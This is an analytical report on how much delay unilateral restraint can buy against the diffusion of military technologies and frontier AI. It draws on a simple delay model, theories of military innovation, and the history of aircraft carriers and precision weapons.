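# How much time unilateral restraint buys against the spread of military AI

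## What it means for restraint to buy time

Military technologies seldom stay with the country that first develops them. Other states buy them, copy them, steal the designs or develop their own versions. Political scientists call this spread diffusion, a term that also covers ways of fighting. Its pace varies widely. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The leaders in stealth aircraft, however, have kept their advantage for decades, according to the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) in *The AI Race Isn't Real*.

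Unilateral restraint is one actor's decision, without a binding agreement, not to build, field, export or release something it could. Its advocates hope that others will get the weapon later than they otherwise would, leaving time for defences, safety work or diplomacy. They rarely expect restraint to keep a technology out of the world for good. Opponents reply that somebody else will have the weapon at about the same time anyway, so the party holding back gives up its lead for nothing. The two sides disagree about how many months or years of delay restraint produces, which can be estimated from the historical record for aircraft carriers, precision-guided weapons, nuclear weapons and armed drones.

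The same dispute is now part of the politics of artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The same month Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

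A treaty on autonomous weapons would change the question, but none is in prospect under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main forum for discussing them, so for now a state that holds back does so unilaterally. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

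### Where an actor can hold back

Restraint can come at four points in the life of a technology. First, an actor may not build it, or may build it more slowly than it could. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) calls the slower approach pacing, which it defines as "deliberately running frontier AI R&D below its maximum speed" while continuing to deploy AI. Second, an actor may build a system but not field it, as when a defence ministry owns a drone that could choose its own targets but forbids crews to use that mode. Third, it may field the system but refuse to export it or its parts. American limits on chip sales to China are an example, and CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* credits them with "a handful of years of lead time" for American companies. Finally, a developer may train an AI model but not release it, as OpenAI did in September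 2026 when it cancelled a release over safety concerns (Parrack 2026).

A follower loses something different in each case. If the leader never builds the technology, the follower doesn't even learn that it works, which can be valuable knowledge. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach could succeed at scale. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same type. Arbel and Tokson use this as their main example of a leader's progress speeding up its competitors. But DeepSeek may have started work before it saw o1. Researchers had long speculated about the technique, and four months is a short time in which to match o1.

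Who is holding back also matters. A state can bind every firm on its territory and worries about rivals abroad, while a company binds only itself and may have its closest competitor in the same city. Amodei's plan reflects this, since the only step Anthropic takes alone is to give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access to its work. Limits on the rate of progress come later and require the participation of other companies and, for some forms of coordination, government support.

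### Five terms from AI and weapons policy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term in nearly this way. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), California's Senate Bill 53 instead defines a frontier model as any foundation model (a large model on which developers build other systems) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because the frontier moves, a follower can match last year's best model and still be behind, so the time that restraint buys has to refer to a fixed level of capability.

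Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls it "the most important ingredient" in frontier models, though Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in who gets AI chips.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces. A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but it cannot take the parameters back once it has published them.

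Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower only needs to be able to query the stronger model, not to have access to its parameters. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The full definition, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers systems that a human supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't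 Need an Overhaul*, a weapon counts as autonomous if it is both able and authorised to select targets itself. A state can therefore hold back just by withholding the authorisation, and it can reverse that choice with an order.

### The arithmetic of delay

A small model, with invented numbers, shows what restraint can and cannot buy. Suppose the leader can have some capability at date t. A follower needs a further period L, the imitation lag, to match it, whether by studying the product, hiring the leader's staff, distilling its models or stealing its designs. The follower also does research of its own, and would reach the capability with no help or example from the leader at an independent date T. It gets there by whichever route is faster:

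follower's date = the earlier of t + L and T

Now let the leader wait for a period d. The follower cannot begin to imitate until t + d, so its date becomes the earlier of t + d + L and T. Time bought is the second date minus the first:

- if T comes before t + L, time bought = 0
- otherwise, time bought = the smaller of d and T − (t + L)

Copying the leader saves the follower a time of T − (t + L). The leader cannot delay the follower by more than this, however long it waits, because a follower with nobody to copy relies on its own research.

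If the imitation lag is 8 months and the follower's independent date is 20 months after t, the follower has the capability at month 8 without restraint. If the leader waits 24 months, the follower cannot copy it until month 32, but the follower's own programme delivers the capability at month 20, so restraint buys 12 months. The leader gets the capability at month 24, so its 8-month lead becomes a 4-month deficit. The table repeats the calculation with a shorter wait and with a follower whose own work is nearly finished. All dates are in months after t.

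| Leader waits | Follower's independent date | Follower's date, no restraint | Follower's date, with restraint | Time bought | Leader ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 4 months behind |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 months ahead |
| 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 18 months behind |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | level |

If the independent date, T, is month 20, the leader keeps its full lead through the first 12 months of waiting, because each month it waits also delays the follower by a month. Waiting through the next 8 months uses up the lead without delaying the follower any further, and after month 20 the leader falls behind. A leader that knew T would therefore stop waiting at month 12. In practice it has to guess T, and how much a wrong guess hurts it depends on how much it minds coming second.

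Counterintuitively, a shorter imitation lag, L, increases the delay that restraint could produce. Parrack calls the American lead in AI "functionally illusory" if China can take it up overnight by distilling or stealing models, which corresponds to an L close to zero. The leader then has almost no lead to lose, and nearly all the time up to T is available as delay. Reducing L from 8 months to 1 raises the maximum delay from 12 months to 19.

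The formula above describes a leader that does not build. A leader that builds but refuses to release or export still builds at t, and lengthens the imitation lag L instead. If secrecy stretched L from 8 months to 14, with T still at month 20, it would buy 6 months and widen the lead to 14 months. That is much better for the leader than not building, provided the secret holds. But if the leader is worried about the capability itself, such as a model it cannot control, withholding the model from others does not address that worry. For exports, T is the date at which the would-be buyer either makes the weapon at home or finds another supplier.

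### Rivals, latecomers and armies

Real rivals react to what the leader does, whereas the follower so far has not. The political scientist Robert Jervis described a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they arm in turn. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies the idea to military AI and gives the older example of poison gas, where fear of French work helped to spur Germany's interest in chemical weapons before either side had gained much from them. If a rival's effort is partly a response to the leader's, restraint may slow it. Suppose the follower relaxes and its independent date slips from month 20 to month 26. The 24-month wait then buys 18 months, and the leader still arrives first. If the follower instead sees a chance to get ahead and brings its date forward to month 15, the same wait buys 7 months.

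Which of these would happen with AI is conjecture. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. Qi quotes Chinese experts who see the American debate about slowing down as another attempt to contain China. A newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but it is a reason not to assume that China would see a pause as goodwill.

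When the leader has several rivals, the capability first exists outside the leader's hands when the earliest rival gets it. If the first example had a second follower that would develop the capability alone by month 11, the leader's 24 months of waiting would delay the first arrival elsewhere by only 3 months, from month 8 to month 11. The original follower could then copy the second and have the capability at month 19, a month sooner than by its own work. For a company, the second follower is often a domestic competitor, which is why a company's restraint may buy much less time than a state's.

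Armed forces also can't fight with a technology as soon as they acquire it. They must test it, train people and reorganise around it, and this fielding lag depends in part on adoption capacity, the money and organisational flexibility an actor can bring to the change. If the leader's restraint doesn't change the follower's fielding lag, a 12-month delay in acquisition is also a 12-month delay on the battlefield. But a follower can use the wait to write doctrine and train crews. If that preparation shortens its later fielding by 5 months, the battlefield delay falls to 7 months. A follower in a hurry can also shorten its fielding lag by skipping tests and accepting the accidents that result. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, whose managers were under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash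 that killed 19 people.

### Why a lag is not a delay

Most published figures on the spread of technology are lags, meaning the time between the leader getting something and a follower getting it. The four years of American nuclear monopoly are one example. For a more recent one, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4, an open-weight Chinese model, in April and judged that it trailed the American frontier by roughly 8 months (CAISI 2026). Time bought is the difference between when a follower gets the technology if the leader holds back and when the same follower gets it if the leader doesn't, and only one of those dates ever occurs.

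Restraint can buy very different amounts of time even when the lag is the same. Suppose two followers are each 8 months behind the leader. One copied the leader and would have needed 20 months alone, so the leader could have delayed it by up to 12 months. The other ignored the leader and would have finished its own programme at month 8 whatever the leader did. An observer who knows only the lag cannot tell the two cases apart. A long lag also does not mean that restraint can buy much time. Arbel and Tokson attribute the durable leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, to industrial capacity, capital and manufacturing know-how that are hard to pass on. A follower that can borrow so little depends mostly on its own efforts, which continue whether or not the leader waits.

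In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this point about AI. They argue that the gap that matters for a slowdown is the one that would exist between the United States and China if American developers slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The larger the derived part, the later T falls and the more time restraint can buy.

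*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, notes that Americans who fear China will overtake a slower United States often also say that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. These claims are in tension, because if Chinese progress tracks American progress, a slowdown in the United States alone would slow both countries, even without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and that nobody has measured what share of a given Chinese model derives from American ones.

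The share may be smaller than the accusations of copying suggest. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers distil mainly because it is far cheaper than paying human experts to write training data, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the work. It says the outputs of stronger models mostly help to get training started, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This is one practitioner's judgement, and the part about Chinese experts is partly a guess. If it is right, cutting Chinese developers off from American models would raise their costs and push T back somewhat, but by much less than if they could not manage without those models.

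## Theories of why some military innovations spread slowly

International relations scholars have long asked how much a follower gains by copying a leader, mostly to explain which states rise and how long a leading power can stay ahead. They have seldom considered a leader that holds back on purpose. Their theories still bear on restraint because each identifies a cause of delay among followers, and a leader can lengthen the delay only if it has some control over that cause.

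### Competition and the advantage of copying

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that competition makes states alike. States that don't copy what works for the most successful risk defeat, so the major powers' weapons come to "look much the same all over the world". Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, quote this line as an assumption behind much later work and connect it to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness". A latecomer doesn't pay for the original research, avoids the leader's dead ends and can spend the savings on improving the design. For example, the Japanese navy mostly sailed British-made warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

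On Waltz's view, a threatened state with enough money should copy an innovation quickly. But Waltz predicts where states end up without estimating how many years they take to get there. Gilli and Gilli ask why any state would innovate if it could wait and copy. Competitive pressure may also push a rival to do its own research, which would bring forward the date when it could develop the technology independently and reduce the time that restraint could buy.

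### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a state that wants to copy an innovation needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation flexible enough to use it. His adoption-capacity theory applies to major military innovations, meaning large changes in how armed forces fight as well as in what they own.

Horowitz dates the spread of a military innovation from its "demonstration point", when a first user's actions let other states see roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons this was Hiroshima. Other states may then adopt the innovation, look for a way to counter it, change their alliances or stay neutral. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, which summarizes the theory, adoption often follows an S-curve, with a few risk-takers first, then the majority and finally the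 stragglers.

Financial intensity depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and Horowitz rates it lower if the technology also has civilian uses. Organisational capital, which he calls a "virtual stockpile of change assets", is harder to observe, so he relies on indicators. He checks budgets for spending on experiments with disruptive ideas, and internal documents for how narrowly a force defines its critical task. A force that defines its task broadly, such as the US Marines, should adapt more easily. He also counts the years since the last regime change or defeat in a major war, on the assumption that organisations grow rigid with age. He takes the organisational capital an innovation requires to be the level its first user had.

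Horowitz chose four cases that differ widely on the two scales. The outcomes in the table follow the chapter-by-chapter account in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*'s review of his book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

| Innovation | Financial intensity | Organisational capital needed | What other actors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most navies turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles instead |
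| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Many capable states relied on American protection |
| Battleships | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain, having less of an old fleet to replace |
| Suicide terrorism | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not |

The more money or reorganisation an innovation demands, the more slowly Horowitz expects it to spread and the fewer states he expects to try adopting it. Expensive innovations favour states that are already rich. Innovations that demand a lot of reorganisation give the first user a longer lead, but rich states with inflexible bureaucracies can struggle to adopt them, which helps smaller, nimbler rivals. These demands can also fall over time. Horowitz expects nuclear weapons to become less of a financial strain as information spreads and more scientists gain experience, which brings forward the date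 when followers would acquire them independently, whatever the leader does.

A leader can choose whether to demonstrate a new capability, and by refusing exports it can force a buyer into a more expensive programme of its own, but it can't control a rival's budget or how the rival's army promotes officers. Whether restraint delays use on the battlefield depends on what the follower still lacks. In the earlier example, the follower acquires a capability at month 8 if the leader goes ahead and at month 20 if the leader waits. If the follower's army needs until month 30 to reorganise, and can do so before the equipment arrives, it can fight with the new weapon at month 30 in either case. Restraint then delays acquisition by 12 months but does not delay use. This assumes the army knows what to prepare for, which it may not without a demonstration.

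The theory has a measurement problem that affects every estimate of a lag. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz defines carrier adoption so strictly that only the United States qualifies, although France operates a carrier with catapults. A looser definition would give a much shorter lag. The reviewer also warns of circular reasoning, since it is easy to infer from a state's success that it had the organisational capital. Finally, the reviewer points out that the theory does not explain why far more states operate fighter jets than modern submarines, which by the reviewer's estimate make similar, medium demands on money and organisation.

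### Complexity and know-how

Gilli and Gilli accept that copying weapons was once easy, but argue that weapons have since become too complex for that. A copier needs an industry that can use what it learns, which they call absorptive capacity, and the know-how must be of a kind that other countries can acquire. Before the First World War, both conditions held for industrial states. Factories could use much the same machine tools for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and one inventor could understand a whole design.

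One theory is that advanced weapons spread slowly because they have become too complex to copy easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Small faults can matter in such machines. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's concealment from radar. Engineers learn to avoid such faults through years of testing, and much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they cannot fully write it down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruits one of them or steals the drawings gets only a fraction of the knowledge. Even detailed knowledge may not be enough without the right tools. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but its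 own milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers, Germany and China. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, making existing battleships obsolete, and Germany matched it within three to five years. The two fleets were about equally accurate at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where 2.3 percent of German shells and 2.45 percent of British shells hit. China had far more help in trying to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data that included stealth fighter designs, it obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and it spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, with older and underpowered engines, and Gilli and Gilli still judged it inferior to the F-22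 in 2019.

The development times matter more for restraint than the 12-year gap does. The F-22 took the United States about 20 years from the start of the project to operation, and the J-20, a worse aircraft, took China about as long. Copying also seems to have saved China little money. Gilli and Gilli quote unit prices of $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, a saving of 16 to 30 percent, although they put it at 14 to 20. If copying saves so little time, an American decision not to build the F-22 would have delayed China very little. But this comparison may understate the time copying saved, because China began with a much weaker aircraft industry than America's and might have needed 30 years without stolen designs and foreign help.

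The Dreadnought suggests the opposite. Germany knew of the all-big-gun design by 1903 but kept designing older types until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, opposed more capable battleships because their cost threatened the political coalition that funded his fleet. The British ship forced Germany to follow. Had Britain held off, Germany might have kept building cheaper ships for years, unless another navy had gone first. Restraint could therefore have bought more time against the easily copied battleship than against the stealth fighter, which fits the earlier result that restraint can delay the spread for longer when the imitation lag is short.

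Tacit knowledge also makes restraint harder to reverse, because the leader's own skills decay. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a warhead material that it had produced in the 1980s, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. A 2017 US Air Force study estimated that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost $10 billion. Simple calculations of delay omit the time a leader needs to rebuild its skills. If a leader waits 24 months and then needs another 6 to rebuild its team, it finishes 10 months behind a follower that arrives at month 20, instead of 4.

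Mauro Gilli told the Diplomat that political scientists' most common objection to the argument was that a state with enough will finds a way (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*). He answered that China had worked on jet engines of this kind since the 1980s and that its best ones still exploded in ground tests. Gady raised a harder objection, that China can threaten an American carrier without copying it. A long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million, while the newest carrier costs over $13 billion. Gilli replied that China is also building carriers, fighters and attack submarines, which it would hardly do if it thought missiles were enough. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a state may want carriers for distant waters and rely on missiles near home.

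Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, questions whether equality is the right test. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, finds that great powers can compete dangerously without matching the leading state, and that China is by most measures a superpower. According to Dartmouth's *Smart Authoritarianism* (2025), her later book argues that experts were wrong for decades about China's prospects of becoming a true rival. Sims, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Why China Has Already Caught Up With the United States?*, want measures of national power to include technologies such as AI and 5G, which is a different test from comparing fighters. If a rival can become dangerous with a weapon that is merely good enough, as Lind's work suggests, the time until it matches the leader overstates how long the leader is safe.

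### General-purpose technologies

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that AI should be compared with electricity, a general-purpose technology, rather than with fighters or battleships. Such technologies keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and yield most of their benefits only in combination with other inventions. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Industry had its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

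Armed forces were similarly slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900, and the German air force had a complete set of radio equipment in 1938. Part of that half-century passed before military aircraft existed, but some delays had nothing to do with hardware. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. These were mostly delays in putting radios into service, which was harder than obtaining them.

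Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to favour forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry and a wide pool of skilled people. Before 1914 the Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. But Russian industry imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers, and one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which have few civilian uses. Russia had 18 of them before the war, and the best matched foreign ones. The check is imperfect because Russian submarines depended on German diesel-electric engines, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single historical case proves little about others.

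If AI follows the timetable of electricity, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. This date rests on an analogy with one technology, and Ding and Dafoe proposed it before chatbots came into wide use. They also cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did.

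According to this theory, a follower's progress depends on its schools and industries, which a leader hardly affects by withholding a single weapon or model. Limits on compute have a broader effect because they affect the whole civilian industry. The leader may also lose less by slowing down than people assume in public debate, because American firms and forces could keep learning to use the models they already had.

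### Status, norms and demand

The spread of military innovations depends on what states want as well as what they are able to do. The Yale Review of International Studies cites the examples of North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite being very poor, and South Korea, which gave up its programme once the United States extended its nuclear protection. Japan and Germany have also shown restraint, though not for lack of money. Scholars who emphasise norms say that Japan could build the bomb but has refrained because of an international norm, while those who emphasise culture trace Germany's low military spending to the pacifism that followed the Second World War.

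A state that wants a weapon mainly for status has reason to buy it early, perhaps in small numbers, but little reason to reorganise its forces around it. The imitation lag would then be short and the fielding lag long. A norm against a weapon would lengthen the imitation lag even for rich and capable states, so even a cheap weapon could spread slowly. Despite its name, the political scientist Daniel Drezner's category of "prestige tech", which Ding and Dafoe discuss, depends largely on cost. His examples are space programmes, which governments run at high fixed cost. He expects them to spread more slowly than general-purpose technologies, which private firms develop more cheaply.

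Horowitz argues that explanations based on demand may identify who tries to adopt an innovation but not who succeeds. He adds that analysts often infer a threat from the same arming that the threat is supposed to explain. This second criticism is fair, but his own measure of organisational capital is open to the same charge of circularity.

Theories of demand are also the ones in which a leader's example can change what others want. If holding back strengthens a norm, followers may stop or slow their own programmes, which delays the date when they would have the weapon independently. If the weapon brings status, a rival may see a chance to gain standing by having what the leader lacks.

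### Predictions for a frontier model and a cheap drone

These theories make different predictions about two current technologies, a frontier AI model and a cheap strike drone whose software finds and hits a target without further help from its pilot. The table lists the predictions, some of which are this report's own inferences from the theories.

| Theory | Frontier model | Cheap autonomous drone |
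|---|---|---|
| Competition | Major powers copy it once it proves useful | States under threat copy it quickly |
| Adoption capacity | Costly to train, though civilian customers share the cost; wide military use needs reorganisation | Spreads quickly where forces need little reorganisation |
| Complexity | Hard to build and to integrate into weapons | The airframe is easy to copy; reliable autonomy takes longer |
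| General-purpose technology | Access comes early, the full military effect decades later | As a single application, it can spread well before the full effect of AI |
| Status and norms | Prestige speeds up acquisition | Stigma slows some states and suppliers |

The sharpest disagreement over frontier models is whether followers can copy them. Gilli and Gilli expected military AI to require heavy investment in many disciplines and much trial and error. *You Can't Stockpile AI*, a March 2026 article from West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that AI ideas spread with unprecedented fidelity because developers publish detailed technical reports, and that governments can't restrict chips as they can fissile material. But developers sometimes withhold details, as OpenAI did with the methods behind o1.

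A factory needs more than stolen drawings to build an aircraft, but a thief who steals an AI model's parameters has the finished product and can run it at once, given enough compute. Building the next model still takes experience that the parameters do not contain. The argument that complexity slows imitation is therefore of little use for estimating how soon an imitator could catch up by stealing an existing model. It is more useful for estimating how long an imitator would need to build a model alone, and how long an army would need to fit the model into its weapons.

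*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) describes AI as an "enabler" like electricity and leaves open how quickly its military uses will spread. If military algorithms stay close to civilian ones, they will spread quickly and first movers will gain little. If the most important military uses come from defence research, or if only the richest actors can afford the computing, the leaders will keep a larger advantage. Horowitz's later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, favours the first scenario for most applications and adds that established militaries may struggle to reorganise to use AI.

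Ding and Dafoe reply that this counts the wrong thing as diffusion. An army that acquires one dynamo has not electrified, and by the same reasoning an army that can query a frontier model has not yet gained much. OpenAI made a related point in a February 2026 paper on international security, judging that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often mattered more to the balance of power than particular weapons. OpenAI sells general-purpose models, so it has a commercial reason to stress their importance.

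By 2025 Horowitz was more concerned about adoption than invention. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a podcast interview with Jordan Schneider, he feared that American companies would lead in AI breakthroughs while the US government was slow to adopt them, and that China might "get there later, but adopt the upside faster". If American forces are not ready to use the newest models, a year without them does little military harm, whereas a year's delay sets China's forces back a full year on the battlefield if they can use a model as soon as they have it. Schneider was less hopeful about delay. He said a rival needed roughly three years to follow with the hydrogen bomb, but would need only about three months to follow with an AI model that it can distil. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) raises the concern that armed forces are adopting AI faster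 than governments are cooperating over it.

It is uncertain how well the adoption of electricity predicts AI's fielding lag. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI model can write some of the software that connects it to existing systems and help train its users, which could shorten the lag considerably. This would not overcome the obstacle that naval radio faced, which was captains' reluctance to give up authority.

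Theories based on ability mostly imply that drones should spread quickly, and autonomy strengthens the case. In the same Schneider interview, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of the Economist, said that average Ukrainian pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time and elite units up to 70 to 75 percent. With AI guidance over the final stretch, the rate was above 80 percent after about half an hour of training. These figures come from conversations with operators and developers, not from a controlled test. In Horowitz's terms, the software replaces some of the organisational capital that a force would otherwise need to build through training. Gilli and Gilli doubted that drones would spread partly because drones need communications that most countries lack. AI guidance weakens that objection, because a drone that steers itself over the final stretch can continue its attack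 if it loses its radio link.

Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" to mean that almost everyone can now strike accurately at low cost. With so many possible makers, a follower would probably get a simple drone early on its own, so one state's restraint would delay it little. But a low price does not guarantee quick fielding. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper uses autonomous drones as its case study of the barriers slowing AI adoption in the American military.

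Norms are the main reason to expect military AI to spread slowly. In October 2022 a group of robotics manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to weaponise their products. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova 2024) describes the stigma of military work as a problem for NATO in recruiting technical staff and working with companies. If buyers can find similar machines elsewhere, such a pledge delays them very little. It would delay them longer if other suppliers made similar pledges, but the stigma is stronger in Western technology firms than among the firms that supply Russia or China.

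## Case histories: aircraft carriers and precision-guided weapons

Aircraft carriers and precision-guided weapons each took decades to go from a working prototype to effective use in war. Other states could often get the hardware long before they could use it well. Neither Britain, the first leader in carriers, nor the United States, the leader in precision weapons, slowed its own development to delay anyone else. These histories therefore show how long the weapons took to develop and spread, but give only indirect evidence of how much delay restraint might have added.

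### Carriers reached three navies in four years

Britain built the first carriers during the First World War. It converted the battlecruiser Furious to fly aircraft, and in 1918 Argus entered service with a single full-length flight deck, according to Wildenberg's *Midway* (2005). Japan and the United States each commissioned an experimental carrier, Hosho and Langley, in 1922. France followed in 1927, so the number of navies with a carrier rose from one to four in nine years.

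Britain gave the early followers a great deal of help. It sent the design of its first purpose-built carrier to Washington in late 1917, Van Tol notes in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997). The American carrier Langley, a converted coal ship, resembled Britain's Argus and offered no major technical improvement on British designs, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. Japan designed Hosho largely with British help. A Japanese representative watched flying aboard Furious in 1920, and an unofficial British mission arrived the next year to train Japanese naval airmen.

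If Britain had kept its plans secret, Japan would probably have lost more time than the United States. An American officer, Henry Mustin, had already proposed a special ship to launch and recover aircraft, and between 1915 and 1917 he described using carrier planes to strike targets at sea and on land. Without the British plans, the US Navy might well have built a carrier like Langley anyway, a few years later than it did.

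### Learning to work a flight deck

Early carriers could keep very few aircraft in the air at once. Under the British procedure, which both followers copied, the deck had to be clear for every landing, so the crew had to lower each plane into the hangar by lift before the next could land. In trials, the British carrier Eagle managed only six aircraft in the air at a time. Langley had done no better by October 1925, when Captain Joseph Reeves took command of the US battle fleet's aircraft squadrons.

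Reeves came from the Naval War College, where war games had persuaded him that a carrier's striking power depended on how many planes it could have in the air. His crews began to park aircraft on the deck instead of sending each one below, behind a crash barrier that protected them from the next plane to land. They also formed specialised handling teams that wore jerseys of different colours. By February 1926 Langley could keep 16 planes in the air, and a year later 22. It sailed for Hawaii in April 1928 with 42 aboard. The following January the much larger Saratoga launched 83 planes in a mock raid on the Panama Canal. Langley was the same ship throughout, so most of its improvement came from practice and could not have come from British drawings.

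Navies also needed people who would make a career of flying from ships. A 1925 American law required carrier captains to be aviators, which gave pilots a route to senior command. Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 to 1933, accepted a high rate of aircraft damage in training so that crews could learn what worked. The Japanese navy also tolerated many training accidents.

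Doctrine, the shared principles on which a force fights, took longer still. In American exercises in the early 1930s, the carrier that struck first repeatedly won, so the navy developed a plane that could both search for an enemy carrier and bomb it. It did not write down the underlying doctrine until 1941. Japan became better than the United States at massing aircraft from several carriers, and in April 1941 it combined its carriers in a single First Air Fleet. But its carriers had no scouting squadrons, and they carried fewer planes because they stored them in the hangar, an average of 63 compared with 72 on an American carrier.

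Japan may also have lost years by copying its British teachers. Its large carriers Akagi and Kaga, commissioned in 1927 and 1928, had several stacked flight decks, much like British carriers of the time. The arrangement worked so badly that Japan rebuilt both ships with single flight decks in the mid-1930s. Wildenberg suspects that the British mission passed on the idea, based on timing and resemblance, but has no document to prove it. The Americans had stopped exchanging information with the British by 1922 and avoided the mistake. This case suggests that a leader's example can slow a follower down, a possibility that simple models of imitation leave out.

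Combat settled the carrier's value between 1940 and 1942. In November 1940, 21 British biplanes from the carrier Illustrious crippled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto. Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and at Midway in June 1942 American dive-bombers set three Japanese carriers on fire within three minutes. Wildenberg credits the American victory to better doctrine but concedes that two flights of dive-bombers arrived together by luck. The attack as a whole was badly coordinated. The Japanese nearly wiped out the American torpedo squadrons, and the dive-bombers from a third carrier never found the enemy. Van Tol dates the mature idea of carriers as an independent force against ships and land targets to 1944, which was 26 years after Argus.

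### Why Britain lost its lead

Britain fell behind mainly because its navy lost control of its aircraft. In 1918 the government merged the army and navy air services into the Royal Air Force, and the navy did not get its Fleet Air Arm back until May 1939 (Lockhart 2018, *Naval Aviation Development in World War II*). The officers who had experimented with carrier strikes moved to the new service, which promoted believers in strategic bombing. The air force also opposed putting more aircraft on carriers because they would have competed with bombers for money.

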